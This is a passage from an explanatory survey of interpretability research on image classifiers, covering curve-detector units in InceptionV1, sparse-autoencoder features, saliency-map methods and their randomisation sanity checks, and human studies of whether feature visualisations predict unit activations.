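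The unit responded to tight curves over a wider range of orientations than to gentle ones. One would expect this of a curve detector, because a tight curve turns through more angles within the same space. A full circle, for example, contains a curve at every orientation.

The drawings also showed that the curve units tolerate a wide range of sizes and respond partly to straight edges at certain angles, so perhaps they respond to any shape with the right orientation. Cammarata and colleagues tested this with drawings of angles, which have two straight sides and a corner. The unit was active when either side lined up with its preferred curve, and most active when both did, which is when the angle looks most like the curve. When the researchers rounded the corner in stages, the highest activation increased at each stage, so the unit appears to respond to angles because they resemble curves.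 This weakens the explanation based on orientation alone, though nobody can draw every shape that might activate the unit.

Drawings are less useful for units that detect particular objects. Unit 406 in mixed4a, the next layer, seems to detect upward-facing curves but also responds at two other angles, which is confusing for a curve detector. Dataset examples show that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle. Cammarata and colleagues therefore prefer to call it a detector of tilted circles in three dimensions, but they describe this choice as partly subjective.

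### Abrupt changes, perpendicular lines and gaps

Some results do not fit the simple description of a curve detector. In the plots for drawn curves, changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see sometimes shifted the activation by several standard deviations. Knowing that unit 379 is a curve detector therefore helps predict which kinds of image will activate it, but not its exact activation on a given image. The researchers found similar fragility in other groups of units, starting in the second layer, and suspected that changing individual pixels would produce even larger effects.

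The optimised images also contain short lines at right angles to the curve, which the researchers call *combing*. Combing also appears in other networks, including ones trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, which suggests that the lines are not just noise. Cammarata and colleagues cite weak evidence of something similar in monkeys. A shape with lines sticking out of it was among the strongest stimuli for a cell in the visual cortex.

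The researchers offer several explanations for combing, none clearly stronger than the others. Curves in photographs often have lines across them, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. The detectors might also help to detect fur, or the perpendicular lines might increase the contrast between the curve and its surroundings. Or combing may be a side effect of how the network builds curve detectors. In an early layer, lines running across an edge reduce the activation of edge detectors, and reversing that effect may be a convenient way to limit how much other patterns can suppress a curve detector.

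The last difficulty concerns the family claim. When the researchers plotted the ten units' responses around a circle, they found two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. InceptionV1 also has *double curve detectors*, which respond to curves at two very different orientations and help to fill the gaps. Counting them as part of the family makes its coverage more complete, but it also makes the family less pure, because each double curve detector has two functions.

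### Rebuilding the detectors by hand

All these experiments treat a unit as something that turns images into numbers. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) studied how the network computes those numbers, then tested their account by building curve detectors themselves.

Olah and colleagues had already described the main step. The full curve units in mixed3b receive much of their input from simpler curve units in the previous layer. The weights connecting a simple unit to a full one with a similar orientation form a 5-by-5 grid, and the positive weights trace the shape of the curve. The full unit therefore gains activation at each point along its preferred curve where a simple unit detects a small piece of curve running in the right direction. Simple units for the opposite orientation have negative weights at the same points. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation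 of the full unit.

Suppose a full unit checks five points. It adds 1 for each piece of curve that fits, subtracts 1 for each opposing piece, and always subtracts another 1 from the total.

| Drawing | Pieces that fit | Opposing pieces | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The preferred curve | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| An angle with one side in line | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No curve | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| The opposing curve | 0 | 5 | −6 |

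The order matches the earlier results. Angles activate unit 379 a little, straight lines leave it near zero, and opposing curves produce the most negative values. The weights explain a pattern the researchers had already seen in the photographs, and this explanation doesn't depend on how often curves and other shapes occur together in the dataset.

In the 2020 talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah presents the hand-built network as one answer to the worry that the researchers might be fooling themselves. They wrote a small Python program that filled in around 50,000 weights for hundreds of units over five layers, using only their understanding of the algorithm and without copying the original weights. *Curve Circuits* reports that the hand-built network's curve units behaved approximately like the original ones on drawn curves of many sizes and orientations.

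This is a demanding test, because the researchers could not have chosen the weights from a vague explanation. It mainly adds an account of the mechanism, but it also supports purity, since Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the original weights of a second cause of activation. The hand-built units were less robust to colour and texture than the natural ones, so the rebuilt algorithm explains responses to drawings better than responses to photographs. Part of the difference might come from the many small weights in the original network whose purpose the researchers did not understand. The copy left these weights out, so its success on drawings can't show what they do in photographs, and a rare second function remains possible.

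### The missing curve detectors

The account so far assumes that units are the right things to study. Gorton questioned this by training sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, including mixed3b. For mixed3b, she used activations only from the part where earlier research had found most of the curve detectors. The autoencoder had eight times as many features as that part had units. She trained it on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with high activations because most positions show background and produce low ones.

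To interpret a feature, she divided its activations into ten equal intervals and looked at random images from each, to avoid the illusion that Bolukbasi and colleagues had found in BERT. For curves, she also repeated the experiment with drawn curves and plotted the responses around a circle, as Cammarata and colleagues had done. Some features closely matched known curve units, and others responded to curves at orientations that those units did not cover.

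Gorton's result therefore supports the original explanation of the known units but revises the family claim. Some of the missing orientations were present in the layer as directions across several units, so researchers could not see them by examining one unit at a time.

She also examined unit 359 in mixed3b, one of the double curve detectors. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with a stronger penalty on feature activations. As the penalty increased, the double feature's highest activation fell and those of the two single features rose.

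This fits Gorton's suspicion, but the researcher sets the penalty, and a stronger penalty favours descriptions that use less total feature activation. Later layers do not necessarily read the activations in the way the penalty favours. Gorton calls her paper a very early report and says she chose examples instead of measuring how common such splits are.

### Ten detectors or one continuous feature

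Gorton returned to the family claim in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (2024). She rotated each image to 16 angles, mirrored every result, and trained a variant of a sparse autoencoder to predict the activations for all 32 versions from the original alone. Each feature consists of 32 blocks, one for each version, and comparing the blocks shows which rotations leave the feature unchanged. The curve features matched themselves only after a full turn, while a line feature also did so after 180 degrees. This is correct, since a line turned upside down is the same line but a curve then bends the other way. The features also clustered into families that largely matched those earlier researchers had identified by hand.

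Sorting features into families still treats each orientation as a separate feature. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that the curve units and Gorton's features are fragments of one continuous representation. Their method is like a sparse autoencoder, but it groups directions into blocks. Each block switches on or off as a whole, while the values inside an active block can vary freely, so one block can represent both the presence of a curve and its orientation.

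Suppose a layer represents the orientation θ of a curve with two numbers, cos θ and sin θ. The first is highest at 0 degrees and the second at 90 degrees. A unit in the next layer that adds them gets cos θ + sin θ, which is highest at 45 degrees, so the first layer already represented that orientation without having a separate detector for it. Different weights would give a detector for any other angle, so the number of curve detectors depends on how finely a researcher divides the circle. With real units, this works only if at least some of them are still partly active in the gaps between their peaks.

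Fel and colleagues gave each block 16 dimensions and found one block that stayed active for drawn curves at every orientation. They split its response into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on as the curve makes a full turn. The first three accounted for 59, 18 and 12 per cent of the variance. The wave that repeats twice has the same value at orientations 180 degrees apart, and Fel and colleagues suggest that some curve units respond at two such orientations because they draw on this wave.

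Fel and colleagues conclude that the large number of curve features in a sparse autoencoder is an artefact of the method, which can represent a circle only by cutting it into pieces. The single block is good evidence for this, but it depends on a method designed to find such groups. The wave percentages are weaker evidence on their own, because any response that changes smoothly with orientation will have most of its variance in the slower waves. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that enough waves can describe any response, and report that their result differs greatly from a random baseline.

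If they are right, "unit 379 detects curves at a certain angle" is still a good description of the unit, but the network's feature is curve orientation as a whole. The family claim would also change, because the gaps between units would no longer count as missing detectors, and the extra features Gorton found would be more samples from the same circle.

There is less evidence from other networks. Olah and colleagues also show curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, but describe this evidence as anecdotal. Gorton repeated the experiment with drawn curves, as did Fel and colleagues, but both used InceptionV1 again. Bozoukov's *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) extended Gorton's approach to later layers but did not retest the curve detectors. Neither Gorton nor Fel and colleagues report repeating the blind labelling, so the 55 per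 cent figure is still based on one person's labels for one unit.

Two copies of the same network can behave differently. Gorton compared the original InceptionV1 with a popular software library's version, which was converted to another programming framework. One type of layer rescaled activations slightly differently in the two versions. This significantly changed the network's behaviour, and she had to correct it before she could compare her features with the original curve units.

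## Saliency maps: averaging out noise and checking against random weights

The attribution for unit 379 went back only one layer, where each contribution is a simple product, but a saliency map usually goes back through every layer to the pixels of a photograph. The simplest maps are speckled, and some methods that produce cleaner maps give almost the same result when the network's trained weights are replaced with random ones.

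### Why a raw gradient map is speckled

The simplest saliency map is the gradient of a class score S with respect to the pixels of an image x:

M(x) = ∂S(x) / ∂x

A saliency map displays the kind of gradient that activation maximisation uses to change an image. Researchers often ignore the gradient's signs, so a bright point marks a pixel whose value strongly affects the score. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) shows such a map for a photograph of a gazelle. The map matches the animal only roughly, and many of the bright points look randomly placed.

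They suggest that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look the same. Most image classifiers use *ReLU* units, which replace negative numbers with zero. A unit just above zero passes the gradient back, and a unit just below zero blocks it. Suppose a score depends on one pixel p, on a scale from 0 to 1, as follows:

S = 3 × ReLU(p − 0.50) − 3 × ReLU(p − 0.51)

At p = 0.505 only the first unit is active, so the gradient is 3. At p = 0.515 both are active, so the gradient is 0. The pixel would be bright on the first map and black on the second, even though the two images would look identical and the score never rises above 0.03.

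To look for such fluctuations in a real network, Smilkov and colleagues gradually shifted a photograph's pixel values a short distance in a random direction. The first and last images looked identical, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, but the gradient for a single pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal.

The scattered pixels in a saliency map may matter to the network. Relabelling experiments on CIFAR-10 make this a serious possibility, because they showed that classifiers can learn from patterns too faint for people to see.

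### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad replaces the map of one image with the average map of n copies, each with different random noise added:

M̂(x) = (1/n) × [ M(x + g₁) + M(x + g₂) + … + M(x + gₙ) ]

Each g is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues got good results when σ was 10 to 20 per cent of the difference between the highest and lowest pixel values, though the best level varied between images. They saw little further change when they averaged more than 50 copies.

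Suppose one pixel has an average gradient of 1 and another has an average of 0, and both fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 2. Averaging n copies divides the standard deviation by √n.

| Copies | Typical fluctuation | Chance that the irrelevant pixel has the higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 36% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 13% |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.6% |
| 200 | 0.14 | Below 0.001% |

Averaging the gradients from 50 noisy copies of an image, instead of using just one, removes most of the fluctuation, and another 150 copies remove only a little more. This assumes that the fluctuations are independent. If the standard deviation of the added noise, σ, is too small, all the copies have nearly the same gradient and averaging them has little effect. If σ is too large, the noise hides the object.

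Smilkov and colleagues looked at a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those from raw gradients. They judged this by eye because nobody knows what a correct saliency map for a photograph looks like.

### What averaging can get wrong

A SmoothGrad map describes the noisy copies as well as the original image. In the example with two ReLU units, noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 rarely leaves the pixel between 0.50 and 0.51, so the average gradient at p = 0.505 is about 0.08 instead of 3. This average is useful for finding which visible changes affect the score, but it would mislead someone studying adversarial examples, which depend on how the score responds to tiny changes. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) therefore describes SmoothGrad as slightly less precise about the image itself.

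The noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. If σ is 0.15, a pixel with a value of 0.95 will exceed 1, the value for white, in about 37 per cent of copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range values add further noise to almost every SmoothGrad map, and estimates its share at up to 12.62 per cent.

A map's appearance depends partly on how the researcher displays it. Smilkov and colleagues capped the highest 1 per cent of values because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. Other methods multiply the gradient by the image. This gives sharper pictures, but some of the sharpness may come from the photograph itself, and a pixel with a value of 0 can never appear on the map, even if the object being classified is a black ball.

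### Randomising the weights and the labels

*Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) distinguishes methods that add noise from methods that change how the gradient passes back through the network. *Guided backpropagation* is the best-known example of the second kind. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU unit only if the unit was active, but guided backpropagation also sets negative gradients to zero. It gave the sharpest maps in Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, although it often failed on images with plain backgrounds.

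In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They used Inception v3, a later relative of GoogLeNet, and smaller networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) or pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST).

The *weight-randomisation test* replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working down towards the input, and produces a new map of the same image after each stage. For Inception v3 this took 17 stages. Another version of the test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. If a method depends on the learned weights, its maps should change.

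In the *label-randomisation test*, researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it predicted the shuffled labels for more than 95 per cent of those images. It could do this only by memorising the labels, so it did no better than chance on new images. Unlike a network with random weights, it had been trained, but it had not learned what a 3 or a shoe looks like.

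Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity between maps in four ways. Two used *rank correlation*, which compares how two maps order the pixels, once with the signs of the pixel values and once without. The third, the *structural similarity index* (SSIM), compares small patches of the maps, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. To check that high values were meaningful, they compared gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, and all four measures were close to 0.

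| Method | After randomising weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| GradCAM | Map changes | Map changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Gradient × image | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Integrated gradients | Outline stays, signs change | Outline stays, signs change |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |

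*GradCAM* makes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer by weighting each channel by its average gradient. *Integrated gradients* adds up the gradients as a blank image fades into the real one, then multiplies the sum by the difference between the two images. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and GradCAM passed their tests, but that guided backpropagation and its combination with GradCAM failed. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the label test.

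In one practical example, a network was trained to estimate a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. Its guided backpropagation map was almost indistinguishable from the map for a copy with random weights. A doctor could easily have found the map convincing because it traced the bones, but a network that had learned nothing about age produced nearly the same map.

### How a random network can outline the object

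Multiplying a saliency map by the image is enough to produce an outline. In this four-pixel example, the last two pixels belong to a white digit on a black background.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 5 | −3 | 4 | −2 |
| Gradient, random network | −4 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| Image × trained gradient | 0 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
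| Image × random gradient | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6 |

Both products highlight only the digit when their signs are ignored, but they have opposite signs at both of its pixels. This explains why Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in the integrated gradients maps after randomising several blocks of Inception v3, even though the rank correlation computed with signs had dropped to zero almost immediately.

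Guided backpropagation can reconstruct the image, even though it doesn't multiply by it. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved that it does so approximately for a small convolutional network with random weights and many filters. Suppose a patch of the image has the values (1, 0), and the network has two copies of each of the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), one with a weight of +1 in the next layer and the other with a weight of −1.

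Only the filters (1, 1) and (1, −1) are active on this patch, because the others give negative values. The ordinary gradient adds the copies with positive weights and subtracts those with negative weights, so they cancel. With random weights, the cancellation is imperfect and leaves noise. Guided backpropagation discards the copies with negative weights, which leaves (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the original patch at twice the brightness.

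The reconstruction works because a filter is active only if it partly matches the patch. The matching parts add up, while the rest averages out. Nie and colleagues calculated that about 1,000 filters, each three by three pixels with three colours, are enough to bring the error below 0.1. Their proof doesn't cover trained weights, but when they tried guided backpropagation on a trained network, the maps for a photograph of a tabby cat looked almost the same whichever class they computed them for.

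Convolution can also bring out edges without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single random 3×3 filter. The gradient at each pixel depends on which of the surrounding filter positions are active. In a plain area they are all active or all inactive, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge the pattern is different, which changes the gradient and makes the edge show up on the map.

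An edge detector, which involves no neural network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps. A bird classifier could plausibly use a bird's edges, so people tend to accept such a picture as an explanation. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias here.

### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the maps for a trained network and a random one can be similar because both are right. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so both networks respond to the digit and a good map of either should highlight it, which means the similarity is due more to MNIST than to the method.

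They proposed averaging over several tasks in which the same image might occur:

effect = sum over tasks of P(task, given the image) × (map after training on the task − map of a random network)

They then designed tasks for which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In a third, they put two small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, side by side, and only one determined the label.

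Guided backpropagation passed in all three cases. For images with a digit and a shape, for example, it highlighted the shape for one network and the digit for the other. Yona and Greenfeld concluded that the test gives no reason to prefer the ordinary gradient.

Yona and Greenfeld's experiments refute the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on the learned weights. But they don't show that the method is safe to use on the bone X-rays, because a large difference on one task can make the sum non-zero even if there is no difference on the task that matters. A researcher who wants to interpret a map of a particular network should therefore run the test on that network and its images. Yona and Greenfeld suggest comparing methods task by task, and say that the revised test may be too easy to pass.

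### The choice of similarity measure

The measure of similarity causes a different problem, which Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, describe for SSIM. For patches A and B, SSIM is

(2μ_Aμ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁) × (2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² is its variance, σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. If both maps are random noise, the covariance is about 0 and the score is very low. A low score counts as success in this test, so pure noise does about as well as possible.

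If a method ignores the weights and always draws the same picture, with a variance of 1, the SSIM is 2 / (1 + 1) = 1 and the method fails, assuming the means are equal and the constants are small enough to ignore. Adding fresh noise with a variance of 3 to each map leaves the covariance at 1 but raises each variance to 4, so the SSIM falls to 2 / (4 + 4) = 0.25. The method now seems much more sensitive to the weights, although it still ignores them. Raw gradients are noisy, which may be one reason they did well in the original test.

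Binder and colleagues also criticise randomising from the output downwards, because the lower layers stay intact for most of the test, and strong activations in them usually remain influential after the layers above become random. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed a unit with random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as high as any in the other. By their theorem, the weaker group has at most about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more to the total when the stronger group's contribution is positive. In networks with *skip connections*, which carry activations past a layer unchanged, the output may hardly change when that layer becomes random, in which case a faithful map should hardly change either.

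The researchers compared this test with another, in which they blurred the 30 regions that each map rated highest and measured how far the class score fell. Guided backpropagation did better than the gradient and integrated gradients, the reverse of the earlier ranking. So did several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the score among the pixels layer by layer. Five of the six researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had an interest in the result, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic of SSIM. They also acknowledge that blurring is an imperfect standard because it creates unnatural images.

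They accept that a map should change when the network's behaviour does. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass. This seems right, since the score mixes the method's sensitivity with its noise.

### Revised versions of the test

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the test in two ways. *Smooth MPRT* ("model parameter randomisation test") averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, much as SmoothGrad does, and randomises the layers from the input upwards. This made gradient maps look more similar before and after randomisation, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, but barely affected guided backpropagation.

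*Efficient MPRT* randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the map becomes:

score = (complexity of the random network's map − complexity of the trained network's map) / complexity of the trained network's map

To measure complexity, a program sorts the pixel values into bins and calculates the entropy, which is higher when the values are spread more evenly. If the trained network's map has half its pixels in each of two bins and the random network's map has a quarter in each of four, their entropies are 1 bit and 2 bits, and the score is 1.

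The rankings changed considerably under this version, and guided backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues also tested how reliable each version was by checking whether its results stayed stable under slight disturbances and changed under severe ones. One of the new versions had the highest average in each of the 16 combinations of methods, networks and data they tried, but many of the differences were small. Every saliency method they tested changed to some extent with the weights.

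Efficient MPRT's bins ignore where the pixels are, so a map that highlighted a bird before randomisation and an equally large piece of sky afterwards, with the same values, would score 0 despite changing completely. Efficient MPRT should always give a map of random numbers the lowest score, but in some settings it scored GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP slightly lower.

Researchers still use several versions of the randomisation test. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, uses Efficient MPRT. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) reports that the result depends on the order in which layers are randomised. For one layer, the correlation with the original map was 0.09 when randomising from the top down, 0.30 from the bottom up and 0.11 when only that layer was randomised. *Playing the network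 backward* (2026) randomises every layer and leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism, but it still uses rank correlation, which noise can also lower.

*qZACH-ViT* (2026) shows how much a method's success in the randomisation check can depend on how similarity between maps is measured. It compares maps of a vision transformer before and after all the model's weights are randomised, using 28 examples. The table covers three of the paper's six methods. The last column gives the share of the top 10 per cent of locations that the two maps have in common, which would be about 0.10 by chance.

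| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH's built-in maps | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

The first two methods seem insensitive to the weights when measured by cosine similarity, but by the other two measures their maps are about as different as chance would make them. Smooth maps can cause this disagreement. For example, the maps (1.0, 1.1, 1.2) and (1.2, 1.1, 1.0) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, although they rank the pixels in opposite orders. *qZACH-ViT* calls integrated gradients the most clearly sensitive method on all its measures, but that seems inconsistent with the method's overlap of 0.225, the second highest of the six.

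Recent guidance treats randomisation as one check among several. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists randomisation as a test of fidelity to the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) asks researchers to report at least one randomisation test, one measure of faithfulness and one of stability. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for interpreting a model's neurons. Two of its nine checks test whether the result could come from the arithmetic or the sampling alone, and if either fails, the researcher should not interpret anything. The other seven only limit what the researcher may conclude.

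### Before reading a picture

The practical question is whether the method would draw the same picture for a network that had learned nothing. It applies equally to the features of sparse autoencoders and to the film-review experiment with a random copy of BERT. For a saliency map, a researcher can answer it as follows:

1. Fix the method's settings and the way of displaying the map, including the signs and the colour scale.
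2. Make maps of the same images for several copies of the network with every layer randomised. If there is time to train another network, include one trained on shuffled labels.
3. Measure how much the trained network's map varies by itself, for example between two runs of SmoothGrad or between two images that look identical.
4. Compare the trained and random maps using more than one measure, and see whether they differ by more than the variation found in step 3.
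5. If they don't, leave the map uninterpreted. If they do, test what it highlights by changing those parts of the image.

The third step deals with the noise problem. In the SSIM example, two maps of the trained network would have a similarity of only 0.25, the same as a map of the trained network and a map of the random one, so the low score between trained and random would no longer count as a pass.

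*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, points out that the results of tests like the one in the fifth step depend on the size of the altered regions, what replaces them, and whether the researcher tracks the score for the predicted class or the correct one. Researchers should therefore make these choices before they look at the maps.

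## Whether cleaned images predict how networks treat photographs

A picture can depend on a network's trained weights, as a good saliency map should, and still be a poor guide to how the network treats photographs. If an optimised image explains a unit, people who study the image should be able to predict how the unit responds to a new photograph. Several groups have tested whether people can do this, and others have compared the activity that optimised images and photographs produce inside the network.

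### Choosing between two photographs

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed people reference images for a unit in InceptionV1 and then two new ImageNet photographs, one from among those that activated the unit most and one from among those that activated it least. Participants picked the one they thought had the high activation, and learned after each trial whether they were right. Someone guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time.

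The references were either optimised images made by the 2017 method or photographs with extreme activations, and both kinds included images that activated the unit strongly and images that activated it weakly. In the first experiment, ten people were right 82 per cent of the time with optimised images and 92 per cent of the time with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were about 3.7 seconds faster. Without references, they were close to chance.

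So optimised images do help people predict activations. But the researchers had included the photographs only as a simple baseline, and did not expect them to win. A second experiment with 23 people varied the number and kind of references:

| References | Accuracy with optimised images | Accuracy with photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One image with a high activation | 64% | 73% |
| Nine with high and nine with low activations | 72% | 91% |

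People who knew about image classifiers did no better than people who didn't (p = 0.44). Performance also didn't differ significantly between randomly chosen units and units chosen because their optimised images were especially easy to interpret. That comparison is relevant to the concern that published pictures are unrepresentative, but it came from the experiment with ten people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference.

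Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that researchers mostly want to know how units behave on natural inputs, and that optimised images are supposed to show this more precisely because they don't have to look natural. Their argument seems right about what the pictures are for, but better accuracy with photographs doesn't have to mean a better understanding of the unit. A participant can match two beach scenes by their general appearance without knowing whether the unit responds to sand, sea or sky. Borowski and colleagues were themselves often surprised that participants had found the correct image.

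### Covering part of a photograph

Optimised images are supposed to show what causes an activation better than photographs do. In their 2021 paper *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues designed a task in which this advantage should matter.

They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit in InceptionV1, made two copies, and covered a 90-by-90-pixel square of each in a plain colour. In one copy they placed the square where it lowered the activation most, and in the other where it lowered it least. Participants saw nine reference images and chose the copy they thought activated the unit more. Someone who knew the unit responded to eyes, for example, would choose the copy with visible eyes.

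In all, 323 crowdworkers took part. The analysis covers 50 in each condition who passed attention checks, plus the two first authors, who answered every trial as experts.

| Reference images | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised images | 67% | 69% |
| Photographs | 67% | 73% |
| Five photographs and four optimised images | 67% | 68% |
| Photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66% | 70% |
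| None | 60% | 62% |

Crowdworkers were significantly more accurate with references than without, but the type of reference made no significant difference. Without references, they could judge only from the photograph and were still right 60 per cent of the time. Classifiers respond more to objects than to empty sky, so the copy that leaves the main object uncovered is probably the right choice. Always choosing that copy was right 63 per cent of the time, as was always choosing the copy whose square hid the least variation in pixel values. Optimised images raised accuracy to 67 per cent, seven points higher than with no references but only four points higher than with either of these rules, which ignore the unit.

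These results are evidence against the claim that optimised images are especially good at showing causes, but weaker evidence that the images contain no information about causes. The task was hard even for the people who designed it, and accuracy tended to be higher when the two squares' effects on the activation differed more. A square of fixed size may also cover only part of what matters, or several things at once. Each figure has a margin of error of three or four points, so a small advantage for one kind of reference could have gone unnoticed.

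### Larger and newer networks

Both experiments used the 2014 network on which the 2017 method was tuned. In 2023, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel extended the original task of choosing between two photographs to nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They had reason to expect improvement, because a larger network has more units and so might need less superposition, and networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's.

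The researchers tested 767 units, usually 84 chosen at random from each network, and had about 30 people judge each one. With photographs as references, participants were right around 80 per cent of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, were harder. More accurate classifiers were no easier to interpret from photographs and may have been harder to interpret from optimised images.

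Photographs were more helpful than optimised images in every network for which the researchers tested both, including an adversarially trained ResNet-50. That network's optimised images were considerably more helpful than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, which fits the earlier finding that adversarial training makes such images more recognisable, but people still did far better with photographs.

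The most important result came from replacing the test photographs, which had been the most extreme available, with less extreme ones. The researchers repeated the experiment on two networks with photographs from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, which still activate the unit more strongly than about 99 in 100 photographs do. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs. When the references were optimised images, making the test photographs slightly less extreme was enough to bring accuracy close to chance.

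Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found that activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly. If the highest activations had formed a separate group, the test could have been unfair, because people could have learned little about the other activations from references in that group. The units that people understood best in the easy version were not always the ones they understood best in the harder version. The 82 and 92 per cent in the first study are therefore close to the best that people can do, and provide little evidence about photographs with more typical activations.

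### A program in place of the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units on people in this way would cost about 25,000 dollars. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore automated the choice in 2024. Their program uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people, and compares each test photograph with the two sets of references:

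d = [ s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) ] − [ s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻) ]

Here q⁺ and q⁻ are the test photographs with high and low activations, E⁺ and E⁻ are the strongly and weakly activating references, and s is the average similarity between a photograph and a set. Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.6 to the strong references and 0.3 to the weak ones, while q⁻ has 0.3 and 0.4. Then d = 0.3 − (−0.1) = 0.4. The program converts d into the probability of a correct choice:

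p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d / 0.16))

This gives 0.92 for the example. (The paper prints 0.16 as a multiplier, but its reported scores are possible only if the program divides by 0.16.) A unit's *machine interpretability score* is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

The scores correlated at 0.80 with the human results for individual units, close to the limit of about 0.82 set by the randomness in the human answers. The researchers then predicted how people would do on units that nobody had yet tested. They picked the 42 highest-scoring and 42 lowest-scoring of these from each of two networks and gave them to 236 people. As predicted, people did best on the high-scoring units and worst on the low-scoring ones, with randomly chosen units in between.

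The researchers applied the score to more than 70 million units in 835 networks, using photographs as references. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores, and the same relationship appeared within a single network during training.

The program uses only the images that activate a unit most and least, yet it predicts where people succeed almost as well as the data allow. This suggests that people may be doing much the same thing, matching photographs by resemblance. A high score means that a unit's top photographs look alike and differ from its bottom ones, so a unit that responds to sand and one that responds to sea could get the same high score from the same beach photographs.

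### Answers by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (*Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 2026) identified another way participants can succeed without understanding the unit. If the weakly activating references all show ears of corn and one of the test photographs also shows corn, a participant can reject that photograph without knowing what the unit responds to.

To measure this, they repeated the task with two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, at position 25,000 of 50,000. These photographs show little or nothing about what activates a unit, so accuracy should have been 50 per cent. It was 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32.

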